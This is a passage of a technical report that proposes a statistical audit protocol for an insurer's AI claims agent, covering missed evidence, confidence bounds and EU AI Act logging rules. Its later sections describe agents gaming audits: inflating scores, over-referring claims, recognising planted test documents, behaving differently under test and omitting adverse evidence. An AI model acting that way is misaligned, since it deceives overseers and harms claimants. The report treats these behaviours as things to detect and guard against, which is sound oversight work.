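Independent certification of TAR would make courts' job easier. Grossman and Cormack wrote in January 2021 that, ideally, a recognised body would set standards for TAR and certify both the tools and the protocols for validating their results, but no organisation had done so. The international standard for e-discovery, ISO/IEC 27050, covered how to conduct the process but not how to measure whether the technology worked.

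No such body appears to have emerged since. The model protocol that The Future Society and IEEE published in 2023 gives lawyers terms they can adopt, but it doesn't certify that a tool or a search meets them. Generative AI tools also lack the independent testing that would have to come first. Cameron, writing in 2026, says they have no equivalent of the TREC Legal Track, and reports Grossman's view that the profession started using them without that step. The law firm Redgrave's June 2026 comparison of two Relativity tools covers only one difficult set of documents.

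Even if a tool were certified, lawyers would still have to validate each search. Grossman and Cormack expected certification to give lawyers only a reasonable chance of success, because a good tool can still fail on an unusual collection or with badly written instructions.

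## An audit protocol for agent decisions

Judging enough excluded documents to rule out a material miss in a single insurance claim is impractical, but an insurer whose agent decides thousands of claims can audit a random sample of the decisions. For each sampled decision, the auditor searches hard for evidence the agent missed and checks whether it would have changed the outcome. The insurer can use the results to calculate an upper limit on the share of all decisions with a material miss.

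The protocol below combines methods from litigation, medical reviews and search research. It is not an established standard, and nobody appears to have tested the whole protocol on a working agent.

### Existing proposals

Joshi and colleagues come closest to auditing missed evidence in deployed systems. Their method, Re:CAP, starts from a system's answer and the documents it retrieved. A language model lists the topics these cover, writes five questions about topics that seem to be missing, and sends them to the system's own retriever. The model then judges whether each new document adds anything. The cycle stops when nothing new turns up, or after three rounds.

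The protocol was tested on 200 queries from each of two live systems, which search about 123 million and 70 million passages. The median cost per query was $1.68 on one system and $1.79 on the other. Human annotators read 180 of the documents the protocol found on live traffic and judged that 73.9% added information.

Re:CAP doesn't test whether the new information would change a decision, and it gives no upper limit on how much it missed. It can also discard relevant evidence, because its judging model sorts new documents into five classes and drops those it labels "irrelevant" or "contradictory". In the kitchen claim, if the agent has concluded that the leak was sudden, the plumber's report of slow seepage contradicts that answer, so the audit could find the report and then discard it.

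Most other proposals concern the evidence an agent did use. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a tracer that runs alongside an agent and links each claim in its output to the files, actions and checks behind it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) sets out five conditions for a defensible audit after deployment, including that the auditor can reconstruct the agent's actions and trust the integrity of the evidence. Such records would not reveal a document the agent never retrieved.

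### The steps

Suppose the insurer's agent decides 20,000 claims a year. The audit has seven steps:

1. Log every query, result and opened document outside the agent's control, and preserve the corpus as it stood at each decision.
2. Define "relevant" and "material" before looking at any decision.
3. Draw 300 decisions at random after the agent has made them.
4. Search the files for each claim far more thoroughly than the agent did.
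5. Have experts judge the finds without knowing where each document came from.
6. Re-run the decision with the missed documents added.
7. Report an upper bound on the share of decisions with a material miss, allowing for misses the auditor would overlook.

### Preparing for the audit

The insurer can't store a full copy of 200,000 documents for each of 20,000 decisions. It can keep one full copy and a dated record of every addition, edit and deletion, which lets the auditor rebuild the store as it was at any moment. An auditor who searched the current store instead might blame the agent for missing a report that arrived the next day, or overlook one that somebody later deleted.

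The software between the agent and the retriever should write the logs, and the agent should not have permission to change them. The logs need to record which versions of the model, prompt, index and ranking software were running. If the agent searches the web, the insurer also has to save the search results. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends archiving the ranked addresses and the content of the pages.

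The definition of "material" has to be specific enough for two experts to apply it the same way. The insurer might count a missed document as material if it would reverse the decision or change the payment by more than 10%. There is some precedent in litigation. Ahmadia and colleagues cite *BCBSM v. Walgreen* (2023), in which a federal court in Illinois provided a worksheet for estimating the "quantity and quality (i.e., materiality)" of the documents a review had found and missed.

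An auditor who chose the threshold after seeing the finds could set it so that most of the misses no longer counted. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees all apply only if the audit rule is fixed before anyone examines the judgments. The rule should also cover how to count copies. The audit counts decisions, so three copies of the plumber's report count as one failed decision.

### Choosing and searching the claims

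The auditor samples from a complete list of decisions after the agent has made them, so neither the agent nor its developers can give the sampled claims special treatment. The auditor may not replace an awkward claim with an easier one. If some claims can't be fully audited, perhaps because their files are corrupted, the cautious approach is to count them as failures. Ten such claims would raise the upper bound from 1.0% to 5.6%, even if the other 290 were clean.

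For each sampled claim, the auditor gathers every document that mentions the customer, the address, the policy or a related job number, along with files that the index failed to read. If this comes to 2,000 documents per claim, a person reading 20 to 25 an hour would need 80 to 100 hours for each claim, or at least 24,000 hours for all 300. A language model, preferably a different one from the agent's, can read them in full instead. People then search the rest of the store in their own words and follow up leads from the documents they find.

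The auditor should also ask the customer to name everyone who inspected the kitchen. The auditor should count reports that never reached the insurer's document store separately, because the agent could not have retrieved them.

The audit also covers documents that, according to the logs, the agent retrieved but did not open, or opened but did not use.

### Judging the finds and re-running the decision

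The auditor mixes the newly found documents with ones the agent used and some irrelevant ones, removes anything that shows their origin, and gives them to two experts. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* proposes a similar check for web pages, in which two people independently score the same archived material using fixed written criteria, and the researchers save both original scores before settling disagreements. If each claim produces 40 documents to judge, each expert reads 12,000 documents, which takes 480 to 600 hours.

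The auditor then runs the agent several times with the missed documents and several times without them, as in the materiality test described earlier. Because the agent may ignore the added documents, an expert separately decides whether they should have changed the outcome. The auditor counts a material miss if the agent's decision changes or the expert says it should have changed, and reports the two counts separately.

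Re-running a decision does not increase the number of decisions in the audit. *RAGWarrant* (2026) describes an evaluation that ran 4,985 examples ten times each, producing 49,850 rows of results. One system's advantage over another appeared exact, with a confidence interval of zero width. When the researchers reconstructed the rows, they found a single difference repeated throughout and marked the result inconclusive. Likewise, if the insurer runs each of its 300 decisions 40 times, it has 12,000 outcomes but still only 300 decisions from which to generalise.

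### What 300 decisions can show

If none of the 300 decisions has a material miss, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 1.0% of all decisions, or about 200 of the 20,000. This assumes that the auditor would have found every miss.

To test that assumption, the insurer can run the whole audit on 100 test claims, each containing a planted material document that the agent is known to have missed. Suppose the audit identifies 80 of these documents. The auditors may have failed to retrieve some of the other 20, and the experts may have wrongly rejected some that the auditors did retrieve.

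If the audit catches exactly 80% of material misses, the bound rises to 1.0%/0.8, or 1.2%. But 80 out of 100 is only an estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 71%. If the auditor splits the 5% risk of error equally between this estimate and the sample of decisions, the bound from the sample alone is 1.22%. Dividing that by 71% gives 1.7%, or about 345 decisions a year.

| Decisions with a material miss, out of 300 | Bound if the audit catches every miss | Bound if it catches exactly 80% | Bound if it caught 80 of 100 planted documents |
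|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

Planting fewer documents loosens the bound. If the auditors had found 16 of 20 planted documents, the detection rate would still be 80%, but the bound for an audit that finds no misses would be 2.2% instead of 1.7%.

The type of planted document matters more than the number. Joshi and colleagues removed known relevant passages from a system's first results and found that Re:CAP recovered at least 98% of them. But the retriever had already returned those passages once, so they were easy to find. If an audit catches 80% of planted documents but only 40% of real misses, the correct bound is 2.5%, or higher after allowing for uncertainty in the 40%. An auditor couldn't detect this difference in catch rates from the planted documents alone. The protocol's guarantee is therefore weaker in principle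 than one from a random sample of the excluded pool, which doesn't depend on how hard the missed documents are to find.

With three misses, the best estimate is that 1% of decisions have a miss the audit can catch, or 1.25% after correcting for the 80% catch rate. The corrected rate is about 250 decisions a year, and the upper bound of 4.1% is about 820. The insurer can reopen the three claims and look for a common cause, but it can't discard them from the results or keep adding decisions until the bound is low enough. If it wants to show a rate of at most 1.0% while allowing for three misses, it has to plan from the start to audit 773 decisions, even if the audit catches every miss.

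Results from a similar setting suggest that a clean audit is unlikely. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about an invented archive of finance and insurance documents. The models answered each question three times, first with only the documents that contained the answer and then with the whole archive. Accuracy was 4 to 18 percentage points lower with the whole archive, ranging from 67.5% to 80.5%. A loss of that size would mean about 12 to 53 extra errors in 300 decisions.

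Some of these errors may not be material misses, since a model can find the right document and then misread it. Sánchez also found that some of the study's conclusions depended on how the automatic grader scored answers. Still, an insurer whose first audit finds no misses should check that its auditors can catch planted documents before it trusts the result.

### Rare decisions with high stakes

An overall bound can hide a serious problem in a small group of claims. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 claims are for more than $250,000, and the agent misses material evidence in half of these but in none of the other 19,800. Only 0.5% of all decisions have a material miss, so a bound of 1.0% would be correct. A random sample of 300 would contain about three large claims and would have a 22% chance of including none of the 100 misses.

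Three large claims with no misses would show almost nothing, because the upper bound for that group would be 63%. The insurer should therefore put large claims in their own stratum. If it audits 60 of the 200 and finds no misses, at most eight of the 200 have one, or 4%. The remaining 240 audits give a bound of 1.2% for ordinary claims, only slightly higher than the 1.0% from using all 300. (These bounds assume that the audit catches every miss, and each holds at 95% confidence on its own.)

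Auditing all 200 large claims would remove the sampling error for that group, leaving only errors from documents the auditors miss. This may be worth the cost for claims that could bankrupt a customer. The insurer might also separate approvals from denials, since a missed document hurts a different party in each.

### How the problem differs from litigation

A lawsuit usually involves one large search, so the parties can spread the cost of validation over the whole case. The guidelines to The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* give a default sample of 6,000 documents that search terms excluded. Sampling that many for each of 300 claims would mean judging 1.8 million documents. The guidelines acknowledge that when relevant documents are extremely rare, no practical sample may give a useful margin of error, and that lawyers then need other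 kinds of evidence. Sampling decisions avoids this problem, but the insurer learns only how reliable the agent is across many claims, not whether it decided a particular unaudited claim correctly.

Relevance is also more stable in a lawsuit. Before the lawyers search, they have a request from the other side that describes what they must find, although they may argue about what it means. The evidence an agent needs changes as it reads. An invoice might mention a job number that makes another file relevant, even though that file has no customer name or address. If the agent misses the invoice, it has no reason to look for the other file. The auditor should search again after each find until there are no more leads, and then test the missed documents together as well as separately.

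In litigation, the requesting party has a reason to complain about a poor search. The claims agent often has no such opponent. A customer whose claim it wrongly denies may object but usually can't see the insurer's files, and a customer whose claim it wrongly approves has no reason to object. The insurer could create an opponent by paying a second team for each confirmed miss. The agent's developers could dispute the team's finds and the team could appeal against rejected ones, which would avoid the one-sided appeals that affected the TREC Legal Track. An expert who doesn't know which side is appealing would decide each case.

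The documents in a lawsuit also change less. Parties must preserve evidence, and lawyers usually collect a defined set of files before they review it. The insurer's store receives new emails and reports every day, so two identical searches an hour apart may return different documents. The protocol therefore needs the dated record of changes.

The insurer can replay an agent's decision with the missing evidence added, as many times as it likes, which gives it an advantage over the lawyers, who can't rerun a trial to see whether a missing email would have changed the verdict. The Future Society and IEEE recommend supplementing recall figures with a judgment of how important and unique the missed documents are, and the insurer can partly test that judgment with these replays.

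### Changes to the model or index

The bound applies only to the decisions from which the auditor drew the sample, not to later ones. It can be misleading even within the audited year if the agent changed.

Suppose the insurer installs a new model for the last tenth of the year's claims. The old model never missed material evidence, but the new one misses it in 8% of decisions. The rate for the whole year is 0.8%, so a random sample of 300 decisions has a 9% chance of containing no misses. If that happens, the insurer would report an upper bound of 1.0%, which is correct for the year, but the new model's miss rate is eight times as high.

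The auditor should therefore group decisions by version and report a bound for each. A new version with no misses in only 30 audited decisions has a bound of 9.5%, which reflects how little the audit has shown about it.

The insurer can also catch sudden changes by auditing 25 decisions a month instead of 300 at the end of the year. It should set a rule in advance for when to investigate, such as whenever two or more of the 25 have a material miss. If 1% of decisions have a material miss that the audit can detect, this rule will cause a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate jumps to 10%, the insurer will have a 73% chance of noticing within the first month. Smaller changes would take longer to detect.

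A change to the index or search engine can be as damaging as a new model. Before each change, the insurer can rerun the same test claims on the old and new versions and compare how many known material documents each finds. Joshi and colleagues recommend running Re:CAP at this point too, but one run may not be enough, because the difference in its average count of missing topics between keyword search and a better hybrid search was only about 1.5 times the normal variation between identical runs.

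Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also offer stress-test certificates, which are guarantees that cover only the kinds of change the auditor describes in advance, so the certificates would not cover an unexpected failure in a future software update.

### Agents tuned to pass the audit

If developers use audit results to improve the agent, they may train it to do well on the audit without making its decisions better. *Loyal Agents* (2026) gives an example involving agents trained to protect the interests of the people they act for. After training, the agents' faithfulness scores, which measure whether their reasoning matched the evidence, were between 90% and 99%. The paper reports that they had become better at selecting evidence and linking it to their decisions. But they also gave fewer reasons, and part of the improvement came from withholding claims with weaker support.

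The claims agent could improve its scores in similar ways, such as by retrieving thousands of documents it never reads, which would shrink the excluded pool and raise recall. The protocol therefore treats any unused document as a possible miss, even if the agent retrieved it.

The agent could also refer difficult claims to a person, which is often right, but an agent that refers every difficult claim will seem more reliable than it is. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6-Luna was the best at resisting unsafe action when facts were missing, but it completed only 51% of permitted tasks even when it had all the facts. The insurer should therefore report how many claims the agent referred and have the auditor check whether the agent could have decided some of them from the available evidence.

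An agent may learn to recognise planted documents. If every planted plumber's report has the same layout or comes from the same folder, training on the results could teach the agent to find only those reports. The insurer should keep the planted documents secret, replace them after use and never train on them. The random sample of real claims is harder to cheat, because the auditor draws it after the agent has made its decisions.

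The runs without added documents provide another check. If the agent originally denied 20% of the sampled claims but denies 35% of them in these runs, the difference may be too large to be due to chance. The agent may have recognised that it was in a test, or the auditor may have failed to recreate the original conditions. Either way, the re-runs would not reliably show how the missing documents would have affected the original decisions.

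*Loyal Agents* also warns against relying on faithfulness alone. Some agents read the permitted evidence correctly and scored well for faithfulness, but drew conclusions the evidence did not support. The paper therefore measures the accuracy of decisions separately. An insurer should do the same, since fewer material misses are of little use if the agent makes worse decisions from the evidence it has.

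### Agents that leave out adverse evidence

An agent can have high recall and still leave out everything that counts against its decision, for example by using all 27 documents that suggest a sudden leak and none of the three that suggest slow seepage. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) raises the same concern about language models in policing, where an omission could make a case look stronger or weaker than it is.

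This kind of agent may also ignore the plumber's report in the re-run test, so the protocol relies on the separate expert judgment to catch such cases. The expert should not use the agent's explanation as a guide, because the explanation may leave out the same evidence.

The auditor can test for one-sidedness by planting documents that differ mainly in the outcome they support. One version of a plumber's report might describe a pipe that burst that morning, and another a joint that had dripped for months. The auditor should give both versions the same format, length and location in the store, and put them in separate copies of similar claims.

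Suppose the agent uses 90 of 100 reports that favour approval but 70 of 100 that favour denial. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 31, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 20 reports of each kind, the same percentages would give an interval from about −4 to 44, so the auditor couldn't rule out that the agent treated both kinds equally.

The logs help locate the cause. If the agent never retrieved the unfavourable reports, its queries may have used words that only the favourable ones contained. If it opened them but left them out of its reasons, the problem lies in how it weighs or reports evidence. Neither pattern proves that the agent deliberately hid evidence, but the insurer has to fix the problem whatever the cause.

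Omissions that happen only under rare conditions are much harder to catch. If the agent leaves out adverse evidence in one decision in 1,000, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor can improve the odds by oversampling situations where an omission would benefit someone, such as unusually large payments or claims just below the threshold for human review. These situations need their own strata, and auditors have to think of them in advance.

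### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most relevant logging duties, but they don't yet apply. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires the companies that use them to assign competent people to do so.

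These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them, partly because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. The official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation entered into force |
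| 2 September 2027 | The European Commission must have issued guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products covered by specified EU safety laws |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in use when the duties began |

Other high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly. An insurer that installed a high-risk system in 2026 and did not change its design could therefore remain outside these rules after December 2027.

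The kitchen claims agent is probably not high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says the high-risk category includes some systems that control access to essential services, such as credit scoring for loans. The Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but doesn't mention household claims. Insurance and data-protection laws may impose other duties on the insurer.

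Even for a high-risk system, the logging rules would not require the audit described above, because they cover the system's operation and don't require anyone to preserve the corpus or sample documents the system never retrieved. Keeping logs for six months is also not enough for a yearly audit, since the insurer could delete January's logs before the auditor drew the sample in December. The insurer should keep the logs and the record of changes at least until the audit is complete and customers can no longer dispute the decisions.

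The monitoring rules may eventually be more useful. According to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, providers of high-risk systems must still have a system and a plan for monitoring them after release, but the Commission will now issue guidance instead of a binding template. That guidance could recommend checking for missed evidence, though the amended law doesn't require it to.

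The amendments also give the EU's AI Office more power over certain systems, including many in which the same company developed both the general-purpose model and the product built on it. The office can order a company to keep data that the office needs to assess compliance, and can appoint independent auditors. There are exceptions, including for some systems from financial institutions. An order to keep data can't restore a corpus that nobody saved, so an insurer that wants to be able to audit this year's decisions has to start preserving the documents now.
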